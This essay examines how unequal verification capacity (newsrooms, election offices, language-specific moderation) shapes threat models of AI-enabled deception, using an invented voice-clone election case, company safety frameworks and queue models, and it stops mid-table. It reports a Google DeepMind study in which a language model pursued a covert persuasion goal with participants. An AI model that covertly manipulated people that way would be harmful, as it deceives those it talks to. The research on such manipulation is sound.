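# Unequal verification capacity in threat models of AI-enabled deception

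## What verification capacity is and where threat models leave it out

Verification capacity is the ability of a community or institution to notice a suspect claim, check it, publish the result and reach those who saw the claim, in time to matter. It depends on reporters, an election office that answers its phone, software that works in the local language and a channel people already follow. Places have very different amounts of it. AI-enabled deception is the use of AI to make false recordings, images and text that mislead people. Assessments of it mostly focus on what the AI can do and pay much less attention to differences in verification capacity.

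### One clip in two places

In an invented case, a forty-second voice message starts to circulate in chat groups two days before a vote. Someone has used AI to clone the voice of the district's best-known politician from a few old interviews. The message says that a flood has closed voters' polling stations and that they can vote a day late. It appears in two places, each time in the local language. One is a country with several newsrooms and a staffed election authority. The other is a region that has its own small language and neither of those institutions.

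Somebody first has to notice that the message is suspect, and people are bad at telling this by listening. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80 percent of the time. Suspicion has to come from other knowledge, for instance that the law allows no late voting. In the country, the election authority's duty officer knows this, and a listener forwards her the clip within the hour. In the region, plenty of people find the message odd, but none of them has anyone to send it to.

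The duty officer takes twenty minutes to check. She rings the politician, who denies everything, and looks at the list of open polling stations. A schoolteacher in the region tries to do the same, but an office in the distant capital holds the list. Its phone line operates in the national language and closes at five, so she gets her answer the next morning.

She now knows the truth but can publish it only in a chat group of thirty parents. In the country, the authority posts a denial and three newsrooms carry it. Through radio bulletins and the newsrooms' channels on the chat app, the denial reaches most of the people who heard the clip. In the region, a national newspaper picks up the story on the third day, in the national language, after the polls have closed.

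The last step is belief. Some listeners in the country distrust the authority and still think the stations are shut. The few people in the region who read the newspaper have to weigh a distant paper against a voice they have known for years, and whatever they decide comes too late to affect the vote.

To counter a deceptive message, someone must notice it, check it and publish the finding, and the audience must then see the finding and believe it. Verification capacity covers the first four of these steps and the time they take. It leaves out belief, the purpose of the other steps, because belief depends on the audience as much as on the checkers. Belief is also closely related to susceptibility, which is how readily people change their beliefs or behaviour when they meet a deceptive message, whether or not anyone checks it. Susceptibility is a separate variable because a population can be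 hard to fool even if it has no checkers.

Each step depends on the one before it, so one weak step can make the whole process fail. If each of the first four succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, a correction reaches the audience of about 66 percent of false claims. If any one of the four instead succeeds one time in ten, the figure drops to about 7 percent. A better tool for checking recordings would have done little to help the schoolteacher, who had already found out the truth by telephone.

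Speed also matters. Time to correction is the time between a false claim's first appearance and the publication of a check that its audience can find. It was a few hours in the country and at best three days in the region. Three days might be soon enough to correct a false rumour about a vaccine, but if a vote is two days away, the correction will arrive too late.

### Two different asymmetries

Writing on AI and disinformation often emphasizes an imbalance between attackers and checkers, since a false claim takes little effort to make but can take an afternoon to check. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *The Verification Crisis*, argue that generative AI has pushed the marginal cost of convincing fakes toward zero. Cheaper fakes increase the load on checkers, meaning the number of suspect claims that arrive in a given time. The 21 experts in the paper's survey rated the effectiveness of technical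 detection tools at about 3.4 out of 7 on average. The attackers' advantage has limits, though. Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing content often costs more than producing it, and they put the AI-generated share of content flagged as misleading on social media at only around 1 percent.

In both halves of the invented case, the forger had the same cheap tool, while the duty officer and the schoolteacher had to do slow work by hand. Because this imbalance between attackers and checkers was present in both halves, it cannot explain why the country recovered and the region did not. The explanation has to come from the gap between the two groups of defenders.

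The gap between attackers and checkers and the gap among checkers themselves can change independently, even in opposite directions. A detector that works well in English but badly in other languages helps checkers as a whole catch up with attackers, but it leaves small-language regions further behind other regions. Cheaper voice cloning makes checking harder everywhere and may not change how regions rank against each other.

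Language is one of the more obvious sources of the gap between defenders. A low-resource language is one with little digital text and training data, however many people speak it. Urdu has several times as many speakers as Dutch but far less of the online text that language models learn from. Models therefore read, translate and transcribe such languages less well, and checking software that relies on those models is less reliable too. The law blog Inside Privacy, in a summary of the 2026 safety report, lists unfamiliar languages and cultural contexts among the conditions under which AI performs worse. Loth and colleagues mention a "vernacular gap" raised by respondents from the Global South, but their survey is weak evidence for it because only one of the 21 experts came from South and Central Asia, one from East and Southeast Asia, and none from Africa or Latin America.

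Scarce data also handicaps attackers. A cloned voice may have the wrong accent, and a machine-written script may read like a bad translation. A small language also does not have to mean weak verification capacity. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers, but they have a public broadcaster, newspapers and an electoral commission. The region in the invented case failed mainly because it lacked people and outlets, and better language software would not have supplied them.

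### Threat models and uplift

A threat model is a structured account of who might cause harm, by what steps, against whom, and with what chance of success. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced AI models, uses "risk modelling" instead because "threat model" has a specific meaning in computer security. In a threat model for the voice clip, a campaign worker with a laptop might collect interviews, clone the voice, write a script and plant the message in chat groups. The targets are the voters of one district, and the attack succeeds if enough of them stay at home. Verification capacity belongs in the description of the target, and it directly affects the chance of success.

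Uplift is the increase in risk from attackers having AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (attacks succeed more often), volume uplift (attackers can launch more of them) and target uplift (attackers can go after larger, more valuable and better defended victims).

The result of any such comparison depends on the baseline. The misuse thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refer to additional harm relative to a world without generative AI. Some companies describe the risk they will tolerate in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Once a good voice cloner is free online, the next one adds almost nothing by that standard, but the region is no safer. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments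 can add up to a large increase in total risk even when each release looks acceptable.

Weak verification capacity raises the risk of deception in a region, but not necessarily the uplift that AI gives an attacker. If nobody there could expose a local mimic's crude impersonation, a local forger gains little from AI. An outsider who does not speak the language gains much more, because they could not produce the impersonation without AI. A threat model for the region therefore has to specify both the attacker and the defences.

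### How company safety frameworks work

Many leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, most of which center on if-then commitments. If a model passes a capability threshold, which is a predefined level of some dangerous ability, the developer applies certain safeguards.

In Google's version 3.1, from April 2026, the company first identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so, which it calls a critical capability level. Tests known as early warning evaluations estimate how close a new model is to that level. If the model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses the danger more closely and draws up a response plan. Most plans combine protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft with limiting misuse through measures such as monitoring, action against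 accounts and training the model to behave safely. If a model reaches the critical level, staff also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must accept it before the model is released outside the company.

Anthropic's original policy worked in much the same way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it matched capability levels with required safeguards, and the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, has chapters on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, and it puts its notes on the AI Safety Levels, the safeguards required under the earlier scheme, in an appendix. It is unclear whether such commitments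 would hold under pressure, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes their real-world effectiveness as largely untested.

Deception is a small part of these documents. Of the twelve company frameworks that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, three list manipulation as a risk they cover. These come from Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Emirati company G42. The other nine focus mostly on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act or do AI research on their own.

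Google labels its manipulation threshold exploratory. It applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" among the people who talk to it in certain high-stakes settings, enough that additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably result. The cloned-voice clip would fall outside this threshold because no voter talked to the model, and the lost votes of one district probably do not amount to severe scale. Google can fairly reply that the framework is meant for the most serious dangers and that the company's other policies cover lesser ones.

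Google's reasoning about security is harder to defend. It recommends a fairly modest level of protection against theft for a model that passes the manipulation threshold, partly because the harm would unfold slowly and because of "the viability of social defenses" against large-scale misuse. Google does not specify whose defences it means, though they presumably include newsrooms and election offices. Such defences were viable in one of the two places above and missing in the other, so Google is relying on verification capacity without a measure of where it exists.

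### What a test of the model leaves open

If the developer of the voice cloner had tested it before release, its score would have been the same for the country and the region. Only one of them recovered, so the score alone could not have predicted the difference. The test would still have been worth running, because it would have informed the attacker's half of the threat model. A voice cloner that cannot produce the regional language at all, for example, does not pose this particular threat.

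Murray and colleagues make a similar complaint about if-then frameworks in general. They argue that developers who rely on capability scores never measure risk itself, so they cannot know how much their safeguards reduce it. These developers also leave out the attacker's behaviour, the target and the precise path to harm. Murray and colleagues instead estimate risk from four factors, including the probability that an attack succeeds.

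Experiments on people come closer to measuring verification capacity than tests of a model by itself. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with a language model that had a covert goal, while a control group turned over information cards that also favoured one side. Everyone then gave a final view and received two requests to act on it, one of them involving money. The results differed significantly between the three countries, and the researchers caution that findings from one region may not generalise to others. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently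 predict how often it succeeded, so measuring a model's behaviour alone is a weak guide to its effect on people.

This design includes no outside checking. The participant talks to the model, and no journalist, neighbour or election officer joins the conversation before the final answer, so the experiment measures susceptibility. A participant who changed her mind in the chat might have changed it back after listening to the radio the next morning, if her town had a station that covered the matter. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's own summary of the work, King (2026) notes that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

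The European Commission's code lists the "offence-defence balance" and the vulnerability of the environment a model might affect, including the social environment, among possible sources of systemic risk. A developer could consider verification capacity under either heading, but the wording does not require it. The code describes the offence-defence balance in terms of the number, capacity and motivation of attackers and has no similar list for defenders. It also describes harmful manipulation as the targeting of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and it treats a significant impact on the EU market as an essential feature of any systemic risk. Deception aimed at a few hundred thousand speakers of a regional language would be unlikely to meet those conditions, particularly outside the EU.

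Bengio and colleagues come closer to addressing unequal verification capacity in their chapter on societal resilience. They write that risks emerge from a model's interactions with people, institutions and other technologies as well as from the model itself. They list institutional capacity and linguistic characteristics among the factors that may determine which protective measures suit a community. They also found little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI risks.

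## How verification capacity enters a risk calculation

A threat model becomes a risk calculation once someone puts numbers on its parts. In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published one of the fullest attempts to do this for AI misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method, and the cyberattack report by Murray and colleagues applies it to nine scenarios. Neither has a term for a community's ability to check false claims, but the arithmetic has an obvious place for one.

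### The SaferAI model

The model estimates a year's expected harm from one type of attack by multiplying four numbers:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

Suppose 10 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, 5 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Suppose that with AI there are 12 groups, each attacks 25 companies a year, and 8 percent of the attacks succeed. If the damage per success stays the same, the expected harm rises to $24 million a year.

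Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, which is 1.6 in this example. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attempts, here 300 to 200, or 1.5. Their product is the 2.4-fold rise in harm. Target uplift has no formula. Murray and colleagues looked for it by modelling the same attack on small and large victims. They found no clear sign of it for ransomware and mixed results for attacks on infrastructure.

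Most of the work in the calculation is estimating the probability that an attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues broke each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of fourteen goals that attackers pursue during an intrusion. They estimated the chance of success at each step, assuming the previous step succeeded, and multiplied these chances together. Their baseline values came mostly from data collected before attackers widely used AI. They then estimated how each value would change if attackers had a model that could solve security problems of a given difficulty. For one scenario, ransomware against small firms, the estimates came from nine cybersecurity experts. For the other eight scenarios, they used a language model to generate estimates in the roles of five invented experts.

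AI with late-2025 capabilities raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained the increase in all seven. In the one scenario that humans also assessed, the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower than theirs. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions, so the structure of their risk model is more useful for studying deception than its numbers.

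*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses nearly the same structure but subtracts the baseline instead of dividing by it. By that measure, AI adds $14 million a year in the example above. The choice between a ratio and a difference matters a good deal when two communities start from different levels of risk.

### From cyberattacks to deception

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues include harmful manipulation among the risks they want the method to cover. They make no such claim for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as labour market disruption. The method suits the cloned voice message that told people to vote a day late, but not a gradual loss of public confidence in all recordings, because the message has an author, a series of steps and a date by which it has either worked or failed.

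Attempts are harder to count in deception than in cyberattacks. In most of the cyber scenarios, one attack has one victim, but a voice message in a chat group is a single attempt to deceive everyone who might hear it, and it might persuade 3 percent of them or 30 percent. Murray and colleagues treat every step as either a success or a failure, though they acknowledge that real attacks can partly succeed, as deception normally does.

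Target uplift also differs, because a ransomware gang's tempting new victims are large and well defended, while a foreign propagandist who becomes able to write in a language with few speakers can reach people who may have almost no defences. If nobody attacked that community before, the baseline is zero and a ratio can't be calculated. Murray and colleagues face this problem with attack types that do not yet occur, and they regard choosing realistic absolute numbers for them as a separate challenge.

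Their unit of harm is the US dollar, and a lost vote has no agreed price. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) relies on a harm assessment developed in a four-year research project. An assessor answers three broad questions about a false claim to judge whether it could have substantial consequences, of what kind and, in some cases, how large, severe and lasting they might be. This is a sensible way to separate serious claims from trivial ones, but the resulting categories can't be multiplied by a probability. A risk calculation needs something countable, such as votes not cast or vaccinations missed, and the totals for different kinds of harm can't be added into one figure.

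The estimates also have less evidence behind them. Murray and colleagues had no benchmark for social engineering, the part of a cyberattack that consists of fooling people. Phishing, the scenario closest to ordinary deception, showed the largest increase from current AI, but that estimate came from the language model.

The cyber models describe attackers in much more detail than defenders. Murray and colleagues leave out how defenders might respond to AI because attackers will probably adopt it faster, but they write that others could extend the models to include those responses. They also suggest accounting for the safeguards on AI models by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past them. Verification capacity could be added in much the same way.

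### Success and harm

Suppose the voice message succeeds only if enough voters stay home to change the result. Every step of the forger's attack then has to work, and the defenders have to fail to get a correction to voters in time. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of these two events.

The second number is the chance that no correction gets through, which depends on the four steps of verification. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, that chance is 34 percent. If one step instead succeeds only one time in ten, it rises to 93 percent. A forger whose own steps together succeed half the time would then succeed in 17 percent of attempts against a community with four strong steps, and in 46 percent against a community with one weak step.

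Other deceptions have no threshold. A false rumour that a vaccine causes infertility does some harm each time someone hears it and puts off an appointment. In a sense, the rumour has succeeded as soon as it starts to circulate. A correction reduces the harm by limiting how many people act on the rumour and for how long, so verification capacity belongs in the last factor of the formula.

A modeller has to avoid counting the same correction twice. Murray and colleagues faced a similar problem with attackers' efforts to avoid detection, which affect almost every other step. In some models they set the probability of success at that step to 100%, because the other steps' probabilities already included its effect.

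Verification capacity can also have no effect on the result if an assessor reports only ratios. Suppose AI raises the chance that the forger's own steps work from 20 to 50 percent. The probability of success then rises from 7 to 17 percent against the stronger community and from 19 to 46 percent against the weaker one. Efficacy uplift is 2.5 in both cases, but the increase in percentage points is almost three times as large in the weaker community.

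This example assumes that each community's chance of a correction stays the same however many claims arrive. In practice, checkers have limited time, so a second suspect claim has to wait while they work on the first.

### A simple queue

The queue model below illustrates the effect of waiting, using two invented communities. Suspect claims arrive at random at an average rate of *l* a day (the load). Checkers can complete an average of *m* checks a day (their capacity), and they take claims in order of arrival. The time each check takes also varies at random. If *m* is larger than *l*, a standard result in queueing theory gives the mean time to correction as 1/(*m* − *l*) days. The delay therefore depends on spare capacity, the difference between capacity and load.

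Meanwhile, if the claim reaches its remaining potential audience at a rate *k*, the share reached after *t* days is 1 − e^(−*kt*). Averaged over the possible correction times, the share reached before correction is *k*/(*k* + *m* − *l*). This is also the probability that any one person hears the claim before the correction is published, because the claim reaches that person at rate *k* and the correction appears at rate *m* − *l*.

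The calculation uses *k* = 2.77 a day, at which a claim reaches half its audience in six hours. This is close to what happens on X. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading posts which later received a correction took an average of 6.25 hours to collect half of their first 36 hours' reposts. The shape of the curve is also roughly right. *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts* (2024) reports that about half of retweets come within 5 hours and 80 percent within 16. The formula gives 44 and 84 percent, so real posts spread a little faster at first and more slowly later.

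Community A can check 20 claims a day and receives 8. Community B can check 3 and receives 2. The table shows what happens when the number of claims each receives rises by the same percentage.

| Community | Change in load | Claims a day | Spare capacity a day | Mean time to correction | Share reached before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 8 | 12 | 2.0 hours | 19% |
| A | +40% | 11.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 hours | 24% |
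| A | +60% | 12.8 | 7.2 | 3.3 hours | 28% |
| B | none | 2 | 1 | 1 day | 73% |
| B | +40% | 2.8 | 0.2 | 5 days | 93% |
| B | +60% | 3.2 | none | never settles | approaches 100% |

A 40 percent rise in claims adds about 44 minutes of delay for A and four days for B. B was keeping up before the rise, but it had capacity for only one more check a day, and the extra claims use four-fifths of that. At a 60 percent rise, claims arrive faster than B can check them, so its backlog keeps growing. A would reach that point only after a 150 percent rise.

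In the SaferAI formula, the number of attempts and the probability of success are separate factors, but a queue for verification connects them. More attempts mean a longer wait, and a longer wait gives each attempt a better chance, so volume uplift can produce efficacy uplift even if the fakes are no more convincing than before. The additional claims do not have to be false, because many true but odd-looking stories would also delay the check of a fake.

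Ratios also obscure the difference in damage here. The 40 percent rise multiplies the share reached before correction by about 1.3 in both communities, but this adds 5 percent of the audience in A and 20 percent in B. B is also close to the maximum. A claim cannot reach more than its whole audience, so the ratio for B cannot exceed about 1.4.

B compares less badly with A when we count people instead of claims. If every claim could in principle reach the whole community, the average resident of either community hears about 1.5 claims a day before they are corrected. A corrects a far larger share of claims but receives four times as many. B's weakness matters most when a single claim can do serious damage, as the voice message could two days before a vote.

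### How far to trust the queue

Data from X provide a rough check on the queue model. X's Community Notes system lets users write short corrections, which appear under a post once enough raters with different rating histories find them helpful. In the study by Chuai and colleagues, the median note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. Once visible, notes cut further reposts by 61 percent, but they cut total reposts by only 15 percent because they came so late. In the queue model, applying the same 61 percent cut to the audience a claim has yet to reach prevents 50 percent of the total spread in A and 16 percent in B. Chuai and colleagues also simulated every note appearing after two hours, A's average delay, and found a reduction of 52 percent.

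Some of this agreement is luck, since a minority of notes on X take far longer than the queue would predict. Reposts also measure audience imperfectly. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* found that notes reduced reposts by 46 percent and likes by 44 percent, but views by less. Still, B is ordinarily about as fast as one of the largest correction systems in the world, at least for posts that get a correction. An earlier version of the study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024), covered only posts in English, so it provides little evidence of how X performs for a community like B.

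The queue model underestimates A's delays because it treats A's 20 checks a day as the work of one checker who needs 72 minutes for each. If they come from five people who each complete four a day, a check takes about six hours even when no other claims are waiting, and the claim reaches 42 percent of its audience before correction. The 40 percent rise in load raises that to only 44 percent. With five checkers, the starting gap between A and B is much smaller, but extra claims affect A even less than they do with one.

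Real checkers also triage, taking the most harmful or most widely seen claims first rather than working in order of arrival. Suppose a quarter of B's claims are dangerous, and its checkers set aside other work whenever one arrives. After the 40 percent rise in load, dangerous claims would wait about 10 hours instead of five days and reach 55 percent of their audience instead of 93 percent. Even after the 60 percent rise, they would wait only about 11 hours, while the other claims pile up. Good triage would therefore let B avoid most of the collapse shown in the table, but many less dangerous claims would go unchecked.

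That depends on someone recognising the dangerous claims when they arrive and being able to check them. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that fact-checkers' coverage depended heavily on which narratives were feasible to check, and much less on how prominent they were. The median fact-check came three days after the narrative's peak on Twitter. *Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News* (2017) models triage as a choice of how many user complaints a story should collect before a platform sends it to outside checkers. For simplicity, it assumes that checks are instantaneous, which leaves out the delay that causes the damage in B.

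A real backlog does not grow forever, because people give up on stale claims. On X, most proposed corrections, called notes, lapse. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 notes on health posts and found that 88 percent never collected enough ratings to get a verdict. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never show one. An overloaded system may therefore look reasonably fast to anyone who measures only the corrections it publishes.

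*Beyond the Crowd* also splits the delay into stages. For health posts, the median wait for someone to write a note was 10.4 hours, and the rating stage took another 7.2 hours. The queue model leaves out the time before anyone submits the claim for checking. In the region with no newsroom, people who found the voice message odd had nobody to send it to, so it would never have joined the queue. A low load can mean that a community receives few false claims, or that nobody there is in a position to notice them.

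The 40 percent increase in load is illustrative, not a forecast. If AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the misleading content flagged on social media, as Bengio and colleagues report, it has probably not yet raised the load by nearly that much. Checkers can also use AI. If it raised B's capacity by 40 percent along with its load, the average delay would fall from 24 hours to 17. B's delays get longer only when load grows faster than capacity.

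Raters on X have recently not kept up with the growing number of submitted notes. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, report that submissions rose by 59 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The total number of ratings stayed fairly steady, so ratings per note fell by 35 percent. They expect language models to make this worse by making it easy to write plausible notes, which people must still rate.

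Arora and colleagues propose reusing old checks. Of 340 false or misleading claims that had received a note on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, a smaller social network. Nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after a vetted note existed, so a correction could have gone up immediately. In the queue model, if software could match a quarter of B's 2.8 daily claims to old checks, B's delay would drop from five days to about 27 hours. However, the study tested only English text and left out claims that depended on a particular image or video, and 27 percent of the matches the software proposed were wrong.

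The formula does not model how people react to the voice message or its denial. Someone who heard the message first may never see the denial, or may see it and still believe the message. Someone who sees the denial first may pass the message on anyway. *Stochastic Delayed Dynamics of Rumor Propagation with Awareness and Fact-Checking* (2026) partly represents these reactions. It adapts models of infectious disease, putting sceptics and people who have seen a fact-check into separate groups and adding a delay before institutions respond. Such a model can describe feedback that the queue cannot, such as corrected people no longer spreading the rumour. It also needs more numbers, hardly any of which exist for a community like B. The effect of corrections on belief is an empirical question, so the share reached before correction is best read as a measure of lost opportunity.

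### Verification Cost Asymmetry

Capacity depends partly on how much work each check takes. If A and B had equal staff hours but a check in B took nearly seven times as much work, perhaps because the records were in another language or city, A could check 20 claims a day and B only 3. *Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare* (Luberisse, 2025) proposes a coefficient to measure this kind of gap. It defines a population's verification cost as the average number of human steps needed to check a claim, plus weighted machine time. The Verification Cost Asymmetry coefficient is one population's cost divided by another's for the same mix of claims. A coefficient of 5 means that checking takes five times as much effort in the worse-off population.

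Luberisse wants to create gaps in verification capacity on purpose, to give a "home population" an advantage over an adversary. The method relies on provenance, a record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed, which is often cryptographically signed. A publisher bundles a document with a signed record of its sources. The reader's app checks only the signature and a few randomly chosen entries, so the reader's work stays small and fixed however long the record is. People without the tools have to compare sources by hand, and Luberisse argues that under censorship their work grows with the square of the number of sources.

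In an experiment, 240 people judged health claims under time pressure. Those with the bundles took an average of 4.2 seconds and 1.8 actions, compared with 15.7 seconds and 12.3 actions for those without, and the two groups were equally accurate. This is decent evidence that the bundles save effort, but weak evidence about unequal communities, because all the participants were fluent English speakers and the groups differed only in the tools they had.

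The results give ratios of about 4 to 1 in time and 7 to 1 in actions. The paper's most striking figure, 25 to 1, comes from a scenario about forged versions of a fictional government's "Acme Economic Report 2026". Luberisse assigns 3 steps to a reader with the app and 50 to 100 or more to a reader without it, then divides 75 by 3. The paper labels this ratio "measured", although it was calculated from assigned values. A field trial produced ratios between 15 and 47 to 1, which Luberisse calls preliminary, and the figures for people without the tools came partly from simulation.

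The mathematics is also unfinished. The main text gives only proof sketches, and the longer versions in the appendix do not quite match them. The theorem states that the chance of missing a forgery at least halves with every spot check, but in the appendix the chance falls at a rate that depends on how inconsistent the forged record is, and this rate can be much slower.

The definition is more useful than the figures for a risk calculation. Unlike a test of an AI model, it compares defenders with each other, and someone could estimate the difference between them by timing checkers in two places on the same set of claims. That estimate would not be enough to predict delay, because it leaves out how many checkers there are, how many claims they face and whether anyone sees their findings.

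Luberisse says explicitly that the method verifies provenance, not truth. If a ministry signs a false unemployment figure, the resulting bundle passes every check. The voice message would have come with no bundle, and a missing signature is a warning only where people are used to seeing one. Where politicians send ordinary voice notes to chat groups, the genuine messages would have no signature either.

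## Platform moderation by language

Large social media companies employ thousands of people to review posts, and the companies decide how many work in each language. Moderators judge whether a post breaks the platform's rules or the law, which is not the same as checking whether it is true. They still add to verification capacity because many deceptive posts break a rule, such as a ban on scams or impersonation, and moderators can remove a post while it is still spreading.

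### From post to moderator

Software screens posts before any person sees them. X's *DSA Transparency Report* describes machine-learning models that flag posts likely to break a rule, as well as simpler keyword and behaviour-pattern filters that help X react quickly to new kinds of abuse. X may let models with a good record act on posts automatically. Other flagged posts go to human moderators, who also handle user complaints. A platform can use the models' scores to triage this work.

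When someone reports a post on X as illegal, a moderator first compares it with the company's rules and then with local law. Unclear cases go to colleagues for a second or third opinion, then to specialists, some with expertise in the language, and finally to the company's lawyers. A platform can remove the post, suspend the account, attach a warning or show the post to fewer people.

Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review.

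A post's language can affect both automated and human review. X trains its abuse model on violations it has caught before, so the model probably has little to learn from in languages where X has caught few. If no one on staff reads the language, reviewers may have to rely on machine translation. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* tested this with Mandarin posts and found that English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of English translations differently from native speakers reading the originals.

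### Moderators per post

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to report twice a year on their moderators, including the languages they know. A Danish government body, the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, compared eight platforms' reports in *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024). Facebook and Instagram had moderators for all 24 official EU languages, TikTok and YouTube for 22, Snapchat for 12, Pinterest for 11, LinkedIn for 9 and X for 7. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had only two people who knew Latvian and one who knew Maltese.

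Counts of moderators by language are hard to compare, because some platforms count a person once for every language they speak, and because a language with more posts needs more moderators. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, a 2025 study by Manuel Tonneau and colleagues, addressed the second problem by dividing the number of moderators for each language by the estimated amount of content in it. The researchers took moderator numbers from reports covering mid-2023 to late 2024, averaged them over the reporting periods, and assumed that a platform had no moderators for any EU language it did not list. They estimated the amount of content from a full day of 375 million tweets on X and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. They used software to identify the languages and calibrated its output against the judgements of native speakers.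 They expressed each language's staffing rate as a share of the English rate.

Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55 percent of the English moderator rate on YouTube and 7.5 percent on X. The trade publication The Media Leader summarized the study in *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*, which puts X's English rate at 27 moderators per million daily posts. Spanish and Arabic each had 7 percent of that, or about two per million.

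The researchers could only suggest reasons. Advertising brings in more money in richer regions, regulators press harder in some markets than in others, and some languages may contain more harmful content. Labour costs would have the opposite effect, since moderators in rich countries are more expensive.

Part of YouTube's gap could also come from a mismatch in the data. The study compared moderators disclosed under an EU law with content from the whole world, and most Spanish and Portuguese speakers live in Latin America. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that Meta and TikTok have moderators outside the EU who also work in those languages. If YouTube has such staff and left them out, its true rates for Spanish and Portuguese are higher than the 55 percent figure suggests. X's gap is harder to explain this way,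 because X says the moderators it lists handle reports from around the world.

Small languages sometimes have more moderators per post than larger ones. In an X report covering one April-to-September period, 1,117 of 1,275 moderators worked primarily in English, one in Italian and one in Bulgarian. Tonneau and colleagues found similar numbers of moderators for Italian and Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. Some platforms seem to aim for at least one moderator per language, and any such minimum favours small languages by this measure. But if the only Bulgarian moderator is off duty, a Bulgarian post may have to wait for review.

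The study also ranks Bulgarian above English on X. This ranking is less certain because The Media Leader reports 92,000 Bulgarian posts a day, and one moderator for that many would be about 11 moderators per million daily posts, well below the English rate. The comparison with Italian does not depend on this figure.

About 16 million X users in the EU, or 14 percent of the total there, had no moderator for their national language. That overstates the gap somewhat, because many of them also post in other languages. In their countries, the unmoderated official languages made up an average of 31 percent of tweets.

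### An audit of one day on Twitter

Staffing figures show only what a platform could do. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured both what Twitter (now X) did about hate speech and what it could have done. They started with every public tweet from a 24-hour period in September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting, and sampled 45,000 for each of eight languages and four countries, 540,000 in total. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral, following Twitter's own policy. Their agreement was moderate, which is usual for this task.

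In February 2023, five months after the tweets appeared, the researchers found that 80 percent of the 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples were still online. Explicit calls for violence stayed online just as often. The 20 percent that were gone may overstate Twitter's efforts, because users could have deleted some of the tweets themselves. Only 8.6 percent had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. The company suspended 8.4 percent of the users who had posted hate and 8.2 percent of those who had not, so posting hate seems to have had little effect on whether Twitter suspended a user.

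The researchers then simulated what Twitter's moderators could have achieved with good triage. For each language, software scored every tweet for hatefulness. The simulation combined this score with the number of likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes, and moderators reviewed tweets from the top of the list down. The number they could review in a day was

tweets reviewed = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

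The researchers took staffing numbers from X's first EU filing, in October 2023, which listed 81 moderators who worked primarily in German and 20 in Spanish, according to the Daily Dot. They assumed that 31 percent of moderators worked on hate speech. At 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day, with three reviewers per tweet, each of those moderators added capacity for about 267 tweets a day. On those figures, moderators could review about 6,700 German tweets a day and 1,650 Spanish ones, although Spanish had nearly ten times as many tweets.

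Reported staffing prevented an average of 24.5 percent of exposure to hate in the six languages with staffing data, but the table shows a sharp divide between those languages. Average precision measures how well the best available software ranked hateful tweets above others, with 1 being a perfect score.

| Language | Hateful tweets in sample | Gone after five months | Average precision of software | Exposure prevented in simulation |
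|---|---|---|---|---|
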